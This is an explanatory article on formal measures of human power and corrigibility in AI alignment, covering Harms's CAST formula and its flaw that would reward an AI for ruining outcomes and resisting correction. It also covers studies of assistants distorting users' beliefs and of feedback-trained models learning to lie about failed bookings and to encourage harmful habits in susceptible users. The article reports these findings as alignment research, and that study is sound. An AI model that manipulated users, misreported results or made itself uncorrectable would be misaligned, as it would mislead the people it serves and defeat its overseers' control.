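Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other's behavior and what the AI predicts. This would discourage the lie in the example and encourage the AI to share its predictions. But the penalty wouldn't cover false beliefs about anything else, so an AI could still exaggerate the danger of a cliff to keep someone away from it, if this left her better able to pursue her goals over the years.

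The AI may also gain power without seeking it. Suppose it opens a series of boxes containing switches, and each switch controls some aspect of the world. In every box, more than half the switches have labels that only the AI can read. It hands over the switches that people can use and moves on to the next box, because handing over the rest would take time and wouldn't help anyone. People's power grows, but the AI's grows faster. A research AI might do much the same if it made discoveries that only it could understand. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem so long as people aren't losing power. But if the AI later malfunctioned, it would control more switches than people did.

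### Who writes the list of goals?

The AI doesn't need to know what people want, but it does need a list of what they might want, and the list affects the result. Suppose a designer lists the kitchen and the study as one goal each but divides the garden into ten separate goals. If all of them are reachable, a person in the hall has log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of power. Closing the kitchen would reduce her power by about 0.1 bits, while closing the garden would reduce it by 2.6. An assistant that had to close one of them and wanted to preserve her power would therefore close the kitchen, even if she preferred the kitchen to the garden.

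*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a list of goals can be badly chosen or manipulated. As an alternative, it suggests treating every state in the AI's model of the world as a possible goal. This avoids the need for a separate list, but the result still depends on how finely the model divides up the world. The paper also warns that training might produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of how people behave, which would lead the AI into wishful thinking. For example, an AI that overestimated people's ability to use the options it gives them would also overestimate how much power it had given them.

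*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, which Heitzig co-wrote, notes that a robot maximizing goal-attainment power can game the choice of its goals, and does not claim that this measure, or empowerment, is a safe objective on its own. It proposes using the measure more modestly, to monitor systems that people already use. A developer could use interaction logs to estimate how often people get what they were pursuing, and compare this with how often they would get it by chance. If the gap shrank over time, people might be losing power. The paper advises against training a system on this estimate, because the system would then learn to distort it.

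Heitzig and Potham also consider letting the AI learn what people want. It would start by weighting all goals equally, then gradually give more weight to those a person seems to have. This would make it more useful, but an AI whose score depended on a person's current goals would raise its score by making her want things that are easy to get, an incentive it doesn't have when the weights are fixed. Another compromise would be to let the AI help its user in the ordinary way but forbid any action that it expects to reduce people's long-term power below today's level.

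### Tests so far

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot's reward depended only on her power, and every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way without knowing where she wanted to go. Moving aside mattered because a robot in the doorway would block every goal behind it.

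The grid contained one person, and the robot had no way to deceive her, destroy her options or disable a switch. The results about menus, confirmation, buttons and false beliefs come from calculations on simplified examples. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large environments where safety matters, and for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail. They have announced another paper on estimating the measure in environments too large to calculate it exactly.

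Heitzig has also tried instructing an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to increase human empowerment but explicitly not to maximize it. The agent often forgot the second part and told people it was trying to maximize human empowerment. Heitzig remains very skeptical that anyone can make such a system verifiably safe if its decision-making is learned instead of programmed by hand.

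## Power as the link from a person's values to outcomes, and how the formula failed

Under Ngo's measure, a person has the maximum possible power when an AI reads her wishes and fulfills them before she does anything, even though she couldn't overrule the AI if it misread her. In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a formula under which this person has no power.

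The formula was part of a larger argument that Harms sets out in *0. CAST* (2024), the introduction to his series of essays on corrigibility. He describes obedience, caution, transparency and a willingness to be shut down as products of this single property, and argues that developers should make it an AI's only goal ("CAST" stands for "corrigibility as singular target"). Roughly, a corrigible AI in his sense works to empower the person it answers to, so that she can freely fix flaws in the AI and in what it has done. "Freely" rules out an AI that secretly steers her, which is the hardest part to put into a formula. Harms warned from the start that his attempt almost certainly didn't capture what he meant.

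### Separating wishes from orders

Harms's causal model has four variables. The *environment* covers everything that shapes a person and her surroundings, from her genes to the AI's policy. It influences her *values*, her values influence her *actions*, and her actions influence the *outcome*, which might be what she eats or whether a neighbor likes her. The environment also affects her actions and the outcome directly. Her values affect the outcome directly too, because they can show in ways she doesn't choose, such as her body language.

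Harms wants power to measure only the path from a person's values to outcomes that runs through her actions. He first considered comparing what happens when she acts with what happens when she does nothing. But suppose an AI watches her body language and rearranges the world to suit her as soon as she takes any action. She does much better by acting than by doing nothing, even though her choice of action makes no difference.

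He therefore imagined people whose orders don't match their wishes. Let O(w, r) be the outcome when a person's actual wishes are w but she gives the orders of someone with values r. In a given environment, the local power of a person with values v is

local power = E[v(O(v′, v))] − E[v(O(v′, v′))],

where v′ is a set of values drawn at random, and v(O) is how good an outcome is by the standard of v. In both terms, the wishes that an AI could read from her body language are v′, and v is the standard for judging the outcome. Only the orders differ. They come from v in the first term and from v′ in the second. If the AI follows orders, the first outcome is usually better by the standard of v, so local power is positive. If it looks only at wishes, the two outcomes are the same and local power is 0.

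### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's example, Queen Alice values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favorite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time, and they ignore her body language.

Alice therefore gets pizza 64.5% of the time, and cake and broccoli 17.75% of the time each. On average, her dinner is worth

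0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5.

For the second term, Harms draws a random rating for each food. Each of the three is then equally likely to be the favorite, and so to be the one the servants bring. By Alice's standard, the average result is worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her local power is the difference between the two terms, about 31.

The table compares these servants with three other arrangements.

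| Arrangement | Orders from Alice's values | Orders from random values | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless servants | 44.5 | 13.3 | about 31 |
| Servants who always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | about 57 |
| Servants who read her wishes and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Obedient servants, but someone forces her to order pizza | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The servants who ignore her orders would bring the real Alice pizza every night. The obedient servants would do worse, because she sometimes orders the wrong thing by mistake. A formula that changed her wishes and her orders together would therefore give the servants who ignore her a higher score, 80 − 13.3 ≈ 67. Harms's formula is based on what would happen if Alice's order went to servants who could see a stranger's wishes. They would bring the stranger's favorite, so her order would have no effect.

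The last row addresses a reader's question about why an AI wouldn't just get Alice to order whatever is easiest to cook. If she orders pizza whatever her values are, the two terms are equal, so she has no power even though the servants obey her and she gets her favorite food. The chatbot that persuades its user to stay and then obeys her would fail in the same way, though it would pass a test that intervenes on her request. An AI that maximizes a person's power has a reason to strengthen the link between her values and her actions, for instance by giving her a clear way to say what she wants.

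Harms then defines a person's power as the average of her local power over all the values she might have. In this example, her power is about 23 with the careless servants and about 43 with the obedient ones.

### Why the random values come from a fixed list

The formula needs a source of random values, v′. Harms noticed a problem with drawing them from the AI's own estimate of what the person values. If the AI is certain that Alice loves pizza, then v′ always equals v, the two terms cancel, and the formula assigns her no power, however well her servants obey. The AI could then increase her power under the formula by making her tastes random. Effective empowerment has the same weakness.

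Harms avoided this by fixing the distribution in advance, with simple values more likely than complicated ones. The AI can't change that distribution by changing Alice's actual values, so it has no reason to randomize them.

But the formula gives an AI no reason to leave a person's values alone either. Suppose a treatment would stop Alice from ever ordering the wrong food by mistake, but would also turn her from a pizza lover into a broccoli lover. With obedient servants, her power would rise from about 43 to about 50. The change in taste doesn't affect the score, because the formula already averages over every taste she might have, so an AI that maximized power would give her the treatment.

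### A price on changing someone's values

To discourage this, Harms brought in a comparison with the null policy, under which the AI does nothing. An AI with policy π then has the score

corrigibility(π) = (E[power | π] − E[power | null]) × sim.

The part in brackets is how much the AI increases the person's power. Harms calls this "empowerment", but it isn't the channel capacity that Klyubin and colleagues call by the same name. The factor sim measures how similar her likely values are under π to what they would be under the null policy. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls toward 0 as they become less similar. Harms suggests e^(−D) as one possible choice, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. He multiplied the two parts because he saw no obvious way to convert a change in values into units of power.

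His formula for manipulation uses the same ingredients:

manipulation(π) = (1 + loss)/sim − 1,

where the loss is how far the AI lowers the person's power below its level under the null policy, or 0 if it doesn't. An AI that takes no power from her and leaves her values unchanged scores 0. It scores 1 if it takes away one unit of power, and also if it takes none but reduces the similarity to ½.

Multiplying by the similarity penalizes changing someone's values but doesn't forbid it. Suppose Alice would have a 90% chance of being a pizza lover and a 10% chance of being a broccoli lover if the AI did nothing, and the treatment reverses these figures. Harms's suggested measure gives a similarity of about 0.17. The AI would still choose the treatment if it increased Alice's power more than about six times as much as the best alternative that left her values alone. Carey and Everitt's definition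 similarly allows manipulation that comes with large enough benefits.

### Teaching, protecting and copying

Harms himself called the similarity term too restrictive. People often change their values for reasons they approve of, perhaps after a conversation about the history of philosophy, and the formula penalizes this as it would brainwashing. It might also give the AI a reason to make someone unlearn values she had gained by talking to it. Harms knew of no better measure that would penalize the changes people object to while allowing the growth they want.

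A reader pointed out that the term also prevents an AI from defending people. Suppose a propagandist would win Alice over if the AI did nothing. If the AI protects her, her values end up different from what they would have been under the null policy, so its score falls, even if she asked for protection. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse than the reader had described. The AI couldn't even build her a fortress where she could avoid the propagandist. In the extreme case, it would have to manipulate her on the propagandist's behalf so that her values changed as they would have without the AI.

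The null policy causes another difficulty over long periods. If an AI did nothing, its owner would probably switch it off and build a different one. The replacement might gradually change the owner's values. The real AI is supposed to keep those values close to what they would have been under the null policy, so it would then have a reason to brainwash its owner as the replacement would have.

Harms replied that the comparison should cover only a moment. He imagined an AI that behaves normally except for a minuscule chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The comparison is then between a person's values now and what they would be if the AI had just frozen. Nobody would replace an AI over a one-minute pause, so the comparison no longer involves a replacement. The AI can also build the fortress, because a minute's work hardly affects what Alice values during that minute, even if living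 there keeps her values very different in the long run.

This helps with protection and copying, but it makes slow manipulation easier. An AI that shifts someone's values slightly every minute always stays close to the baseline, because each comparison starts from her already shifted values. Over a year, these shifts can add up to a large change. Harms considered adding a penalty for manipulating the person as she was or will be at nearby times, but he didn't work it out.

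Another reader suggested that each instruction should carry an approved amount of influence. If someone asks an AI to teach her philosophy, the AI would affect her values about as much as such lessons ordinarily do, without steering her or trying to keep her values fixed. Harms liked the idea but worried about how an AI might use the approved influence. If a propagandist offers resources to any AI that gives its user certain opinions, the AI could use the philosophy lessons to instill those opinions and get the resources.

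The reader who had raised the problem of protection was also disappointed, more generally, that the formula relied on human values, because corrigibility had seemed to offer a way to build safe AI without first understanding them. Harms accepted that an AI using the formula would need at least a rough idea of what people value to avoid disturbing those values. He still saw an advantage, because the AI could learn this itself and its designers wouldn't have to specify human values beforehand.

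### One order, then many

Harms tried the formula on the shutdown problem, in which an AI acts, a person gives an order, and the AI responds. Even if the AI is almost certain that the person wants it to shut down, it waits for her order. An AI that has shut down can't respond to a different order, and the formula gives weight to people who would have given one. The AI therefore makes sure that she can express herself, and shuts down when she tells it to. An AI that is merely indifferent to shutdown doesn't have this reason to help her express herself.

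The formula works less well for a person who gives many orders over time. Harms first tried averaging the score over every moment, which treats the person at each moment as a separate person to be empowered. If her first order was to turn everything into paperclips, the AI would keep giving weight to that order no matter how often she took it back. It might also refuse to shut down, because that would deprive her later selves of a useful servant, or refuse to spend resources, in case a later self wanted them for something else.

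Harms's remedy was to put most of the weight on the present. The AI would estimate the current time from its clock and memory, and concentrate on empowering the person as she is now. He described this as a starting point with many unanswered questions.

### Rewarded for doing harm

In November 2025, Harms announced that the formula contained a much more serious mistake. An AI that maximized it would have a reason to make the world as bad as possible.

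For example, suppose the palace kitchen can also serve a rotten meal, which everyone rates at −100, and Alice always orders her favorite food. The servants can read people's wishes as well as hear their orders. If a person's order matches her wishes, they bring her the rotten meal. Otherwise, they bring what she ordered.

The table compares this rule with plain obedience for each food the randomly drawn person might like best. Each entry is how much Alice values the result of her order minus how much she values the result of that person's order.

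| Random person's favorite | Obedient servants | Servants who punish a match |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 80 − 80 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Cake | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 − (−100) = 180 |
| Broccoli | 80 − (−50) = 130 | 80 − (−100) = 180 |
| Average | about 67 | 120 |

Alice's local power almost doubles under the new rule. But the real Alice wants pizza and orders it, so she gets the rotten meal every night.

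The general argument takes three steps.

1. If v′ = v, the two outcomes in the formula are identical and cancel. An AI loses nothing by making that outcome terrible.
2. If v′ ≠ v, the first term describes a person whose orders don't match her wishes. The AI follows her orders, which makes this term as large as possible.
3. The second term always describes a person whose orders do match her wishes. The formula subtracts how good her outcome is, so the AI gains by making it terrible.

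People's orders normally match their wishes, so step 3 describes ordinary life. A real AI would also have options far beyond those in the dinner example. Harms expected it to make itself impossible to correct and then turn as much of the universe as it could into something that people with almost any values would hate. The similarity term doesn't prevent this, because the AI can do it without changing anyone's values.

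Harms had concluded in 2024 that the second term was mostly harmless. An AI evaluating that term can't see v, the standard by which the formula judges the outcome, so he didn't think it could do much damage by that standard. He also thought that any attempt to do damage would spoil the first term. He had overlooked that the AI can tell the two terms apart by checking for a match, and that some outcomes are bad by almost every standard.

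Harms had noticed a milder version of the problem. The score rises whenever the outcome that one person orders is bad by other people's standards. If someone orders cake, the servants could bring it and also burn down the pizza oven. The cake lover doesn't mind but Alice does, so the second term falls and the score rises. The servants don't need to read anyone's wishes to do this. In 2024, Harms wrote that he wasn't sure how worried to be about it.

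The mistake went unnoticed for 17 months, until Harms found it while working through a small problem a reader had given him. None of the other researchers who had read the essays seemed to have spotted it, and as far as he knows, none of his colleagues at MIRI had examined the mathematics closely. He concluded that people should be extremely cautious about putting a minus sign in front of anything that stands for human values, even imaginary ones.

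### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the subtracted term:

power′ = E[v(O(v′, v))].

The other draws a third set of random values, v*, so that wishes and orders are unrelated in both terms:

power* = E[v(O(v′, v))] − E[v(O(v*, v′))].

Harms proposed both. In the palace, either one removes the reward for the rotten meal, as the scores for Alice show.

| Formula | Obedient servants | Servants who punish a match |
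|---|---|---|
| Original | 67 | 120 |
| Subtracted term dropped | 80 | 20 |
| Third set of values | 67 | 44 |

The subtracted term, however, was there to set the score to 0 whenever a person's orders made no difference. Suppose the kitchen can make a stew that everyone rates at 60, and Alice mumbles so badly that the servants can't tell one order from another. If they always serve stew, the original formula gives her a local power of 0, while the formula without the subtraction gives 60. Harms worried about the same problem on a larger scale. Because power helps with most goals, an AI with unclear orders might accumulate it on people's behalf until they made themselves clear, though it would still have a reason to help them do so.

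Using a third set of values brings the score for stew for everyone back to 0. But this repair keeps the minus sign, which still gives a reason to burn down the pizza oven. Harms also found the repair too complicated to be a natural account of power.

Both repairs give little weight to the case that matters most, in which a random person's wishes match Alice's order. In the example, this happens one time in three, because orders reveal only a favorite food. If her order instead gave her exact rating of every food, as a whole number from −100 to 100, a random person's ratings would match it about once in eight million times. Serving the rotten meal after a match would then lower either repaired score by a tiny fraction of a point. A perfect maximizer would still avoid serving it, but a system that learned an approximation of the score might not detect such a small difference.

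In a comment on *0. CAST*, a reviewer suggested subtracting only half of the comparison term. The reviewer expected this to stop the AI from ruining the universe, but not from accumulating resources and handing them to its user. Harms had already decided not to repair the formula further and kept it only as a cautionary tale.

### Keeping the goal without the formula

Five months before Harms published the flaw, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposed training language models whose only goal is to empower the people they answer to. One method would use a formal measure of corrigibility to reward AI agents as they interact with simulated people. The paper cites Harms's 2024 work for this measure. Developers would then train language models on the agents' most successful runs. If developers had used the original formula, and the agents could infer what the simulated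 people wanted, the training could have rewarded the agents for harming people who asked for what they wanted.

The plan also includes training on examples of corrigible behavior, learning from human feedback, and attempts to provoke failures, so it doesn't depend on that method. Harms had preferred examples to formulas from the beginning. He argued in 2024 that any usable version of his formula would be an approximation, and that people are better at spotting bad behavior in a concrete case than at writing an equation that rules it out.

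Potham and Harms give several such examples. An agent told to throw away all the food in a pantry is not corrigible if it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, because it is pursuing something other than its user's control. The same is true of an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and offers accurate history instead. An AI that passed both tests would obey its user even when the user was malicious. The plan therefore calls for separate technical limits on harmful actions, along with training and legal liability for the people in charge.

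Examples don't settle what manipulation is, either. The reader who had objected to the similarity term feared that a collection of examples would mix several ideas of "don't manipulate", and that luck would determine which one an AI learned. Harms suggested starting with a narrow set of familiar tasks and examples that nobody would dispute, and training the AI to do nothing outside those tasks until researchers understood it better.

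He still considers corrigibility a better goal than human values. It is simpler, so developers have less to get exactly right. If they make a small mistake, the AI may still let them fix it, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values might resist. Potham and Harms suggest that an almost corrigible AI would even help people make it more corrigible, so small errors would shrink over time.

Harms became less confident of this in November 2025. An AI can behave almost perfectly and still need an entirely different design to become fully corrigible, so a small adjustment may not be enough. Its developers may also fix every error they can see long before they have fixed them all. He compared this to a car engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can stop the noise without fixing the fault, and will discover the mistake when someone drives the car. Discovering such a mistake by running a very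 powerful AI could be catastrophic.

In 2026, Harms began managing a fund for corrigibility research. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promises at least $200,000 in grants and prizes that year, and welcomes work on the risks of corrigibility, including the risk that it concentrates power in whoever controls the AI. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026), he writes that formal mathematics has a limited role in building today's AI systems but is extremely valuable for testing intuitions. Almost none of the more than 100 applicants proposed to work on formal mathematics.

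*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) lists eight grants worth $132,000 in total, including $20,000 for Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu to spend eight weeks on a new formal definition. They plan to base it on observable things, such as written instructions and records of people correcting an AI, and to verify their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Such a check might have exposed the earlier mistake. In 2024, Harms argued informally that an AI maximizing his formula would follow orders, and anyone who had tried to prove this in Lean would have failed.

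## How assistants in use shape people's decisions

Under Harms's formula, a person has no power if an assistant determines what she asks for. Researchers have begun to look for this kind of influence in real conversations, where they can't set a user's values and see what changes.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy before nature, or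 draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Sharma and colleagues define empowerment differently from Klyubin. They would call a prisoner empowered within her situation, despite her few options, if she understands it and acts on her own values. Their definition is closer to Harms's link between values and actions, but a transcript rarely shows what a user values or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly count the *potential* for distortion. Doctors have the same potential, because they control both a patient's treatment and much of what she knows about it, but this usually causes no harm.

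### Rare in percentages, common in relationships

Claude models rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. The rating for beliefs is severe if the assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information. The rating for value judgments is severe if the user systematically hands over her moral judgments to the assistant, and the rating for actions is severe if she systematically hands over her decisions in many areas of life. Role-play doesn't count, and ratings are generally lower if the user argues back.

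Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An unofficial summary, *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The assistant seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, for instance that her family was conspiring against her.

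The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users showed signs of having acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

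A user's regret is the nearest thing in these transcripts to evidence of what she would otherwise have done. Regret is easy to miss because she may never return to the chat to express it, and most users who adopted false beliefs went on believing them. Without it, it is hard to tell from a transcript whether the assistant changed what the user did. If she asks for a breakup message and sends it unchanged, it may be just what she would have written herself, like the predictable code that the coding assistants completed. The study therefore measures neither counterfactual dependence nor empowerment.

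### Fifty conversations to check 1.5 million

The rates also depend on how well one AI model can judge another's conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded everything that looked irrelevant, which left 110,233 conversations for the larger Claude Opus 4.5 to rate. In a separate test, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one rated moderate or severe, so the study probably missed some cases.

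To check the larger model, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, the three above and four for risk factors such as emotional attachment. The model matched the person's rating 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time. But each scale has only four levels, so a rating of severe for a moderate case counts as within one level.

This check can't establish how common severe cases are. If the model wrongly rated 1 in 100 of the 110,233 conversations as severe for distorted beliefs, that would produce about 1,100 false cases, or 0.074% of the whole sample, almost as many as the study found. Nobody has shown that this happened, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out an error rate of 1%, especially because the researchers deliberately included extra severe cases. The study's margins of error cover only chance variation in which conversations were sampled. Sharma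 and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They found, for example, that their classifier for users who treat the AI as a master had also flagged users who made the AI call *them* master.

### What users reward

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values got a lower share than average, as one would expect if regret is one of the signs. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

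Such ratings matter because developers can train on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested such training in simulation. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from language models that played the users. Each round of training reinforced replies from the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged those from the worst-rated sixteenth.

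In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed and she couldn't see the error. The model learned to tell her that the booking had succeeded, or to talk her out of going. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful replies out of the training data, the model stopped lying but steered users away from booking instead.

In a setting that resembled therapy, some simulated users gave high ratings for encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, while others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage bad habits in those users and behave well with the rest. It usually had a description of the user, but in one variant both kinds of user began with identical messages, so it had to tell them apart as they talked. In that variant, it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users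 and 20% of those with the others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training.

Only the setting in which users asked for advice comes close to measuring influence on a choice. There, a language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with something harmful, such as taking up smoking, and training greatly increased how often users did. Comparing the trained assistant with the untrained one shows how much the user's action depends on the AI's policy, but not what the user would have done without any assistant. The comparison also doesn't measure the user's empowerment, meaning how much outcomes depend on the user.

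The ratings from Claude's users support one premise of this work, that some real people reward replies that may mislead them. It is less clear whether current training exploits this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model did little to encourage or prevent them on these prompts.

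### Testing the assistant before anyone uses it

If standard tests miss this behavior, developers need more specific ones. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behavior they expect to support people's ability to shape their own futures. For each kind, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers selected 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting some for each fault. For example, a reply lost 7 points if it simply gave a student the answer she had asked to work out for herself.

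| What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Follow a user's unusual values instead of steering her toward conventional ones | 42.1% |
| Correct a false statement the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Leave important life decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Help a student learn without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Decline to become a user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
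| Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

No developer did best at everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall and were the best at leaving decisions to the user, scoring 59.5% compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they were the worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining close relationships, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants.

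The researchers also asked 468 people to judge 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the AI judge, o3, scored 0.58 for agreement with the average human score, while one person scored 0.32 for agreement with the average of the others. The AI judge was therefore closer to the typical human view than most individuals were, but people disagreed a great deal about what supports agency.

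Sturgeon and colleagues cite empowerment as one inspiration, but the benchmark doesn't measure it. An assistant can get full marks for declining to choose a user's career, even if it gives her no new options. The test that comes closest to measuring counterfactual dependence checks whether the assistant helps users according to their unusual values, such as caring more about palindromes than money. To measure dependence, a tester would have to send the same question with different values and see whether the advice changed. Even that would cover only the advice, because the benchmark consists of single messages from simulated users, and no real person makes a decision that the assistant could influence.

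### What people would have chosen anyway

Researchers can find out how people would have chosen without an assistant by randomly withholding it from some of them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did this with 1,510 Americans. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, and first said which way they were leaning. They then either had no chat or chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

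The ordinary chatbot flattered people and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, the gap between people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller after a chat than without one. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected such chats to push people further in the direction they already leaned. The effect was weaker with the more flattering chatbot, but even that version didn't push people further apart than having no chat. The likely explanation is that the chatbots also gave people useful information, since the ordinary one made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable.

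Anyone who had only the transcripts would probably have predicted the wrong effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports a similar mismatch. In experiments with 10,101 people in total, Gemini 3 Pro promoted one side of questions about policy, money or health. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behavior. The baseline problem recurs here because the control group read cards that also favored one side, so the experiments compare the chatbot with one-sided reading and not with an unaided choice.

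Asking people which way they lean first also helps researchers detect manipulation. If a chatbot reverses every user's request, and equal numbers had wanted to stay and to leave, a simple comparison with a control group would show no effect. The manipulation would be obvious to researchers who knew each user's initial leaning.

Even so, an experiment can only show how groups differ, because nobody can observe the same person making the same decision with and without the chatbot. A quick leaning also isn't the same as a considered choice. Average effects are a poor guide to rare harms. At the rate found on Claude.ai, only about eight of the 10,039 chats in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would have had severe potential for distorting beliefs.

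Studying those cases directly would be unethical because it would expose vulnerable people to a chatbot that might confirm their delusions. A developer could instead give a more cautious version to a random group of consenting users. Before users got advice, the developer would ask what they were inclined to do. Weeks later, it would find out what they had done and whether they regretted it. This would compare the two versions, but learning what people would have done without an assistant would require some of them to make important decisions without one.

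Users' own reports of whether a chatbot influenced them are unreliable. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people were to discuss a personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Warnings changed how they saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that support from an AI shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it. An experiment may therefore record initial leanings that years of using an assistant helped to form.

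Outside researchers are starting to get access to better data. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three institutions designed their own studies of Claude conversations, and Anthropic ran the analysis on about 250,000 conversations for each. The sample for the evaluation group METR came from Claude's coding tool and spanned the release of a new model, so METR could compare how people used the tool before and after. Such a comparison can show what changed when one assistant replaced another, but not how people would act without an assistant, because everyone in the sample was already using one.

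## The definitions compared on one example

In an invented example, we can set a person's values and see what changes. Suppose she favors plan A or plan B, with equal probability. She presses a button marked A or one marked B, and an AI then carries out one of the plans. If nobody interferes, she presses the button for the plan she favors. The results in the table depend on which of seven AIs she is dealing with.

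1. The obedient AI carries out the plan she picks.
2. The stubborn AI always carries out plan A.
3. The mind reader detects which plan she favors, carries it out and ignores the buttons.
4. The persuader gets her to press A 99% of the time, whichever plan she favors, and then obeys.
5. The coin flipper tosses a coin in private, gets her to press whichever button the coin picks, and then obeys.
6. The value changer makes her favor plan A, and then obeys.
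7. The overrider would carry out plan A even if she pressed B. Today she happens to favor A, presses A and gets it.

How often she gets the plan she favors doesn't reliably show how much control she has. She always gets it from the obedient AI, but also from the mind reader. In the long run, she gets it half the time from the stubborn AI, the persuader, the coin flipper and the overrider. The value changer always gives her the plan she favors after her values have changed, but only half the time is that the plan she favored originally.

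### Changing the button

Three of the measures look only at the button and the outcome.

| AI | Does the outcome depend on do(button)? | Empowerment | Mutual information in actual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Stubborn | No | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Mind reader | No | 0 bits | 1 bit, or 0 if the state includes her values |
| Persuader | Yes | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Coin flipper | Yes | 1 bit | 1 bit, or 0 if the state includes the coin |
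| Value changer | Yes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Overrider | No | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Counterfactual dependence and empowerment agree in every row. Both are evaluated by setting the button directly. The persuader, the coin flipper and the value changer act only before she presses it, so they get the same scores as the obedient AI.

Mutual information in actual behavior does fall with the persuader, because she then presses A 99% of the time. Her presses carry only 0.08 bits, like the decisions of the manager who approved 99 purchases out of 100. With the value changer, she always presses A, so the score is 0. But the score depends on how predictable she is, whatever the reason. The coin flipper keeps her unpredictable, so its score is a full bit.

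The mind reader's score reflects correlation rather than causation, as with the travel assistant that talked its user into a city it had already picked. Here, her values determine both the press and the plan. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines effective empowerment separately for each state of the world. If the state includes her values, the mind reader's score falls to 0 because her press then adds no information, but the obedient AI's score falls to 0 for the same reason. The coin flipper still scores 1 bit unless the state also includes its coin, so adding only her values to the state makes the coin flipper score higher than the obedient AI.

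A better repair keeps her actual frequencies of pressing each button but sets each press by intervention when calculating its effect. The obedient AI then scores 1 bit and the mind reader 0. The remaining problem is that the coin flipper still scores 1 bit, because her press causes the outcome, even though a coin caused her press.

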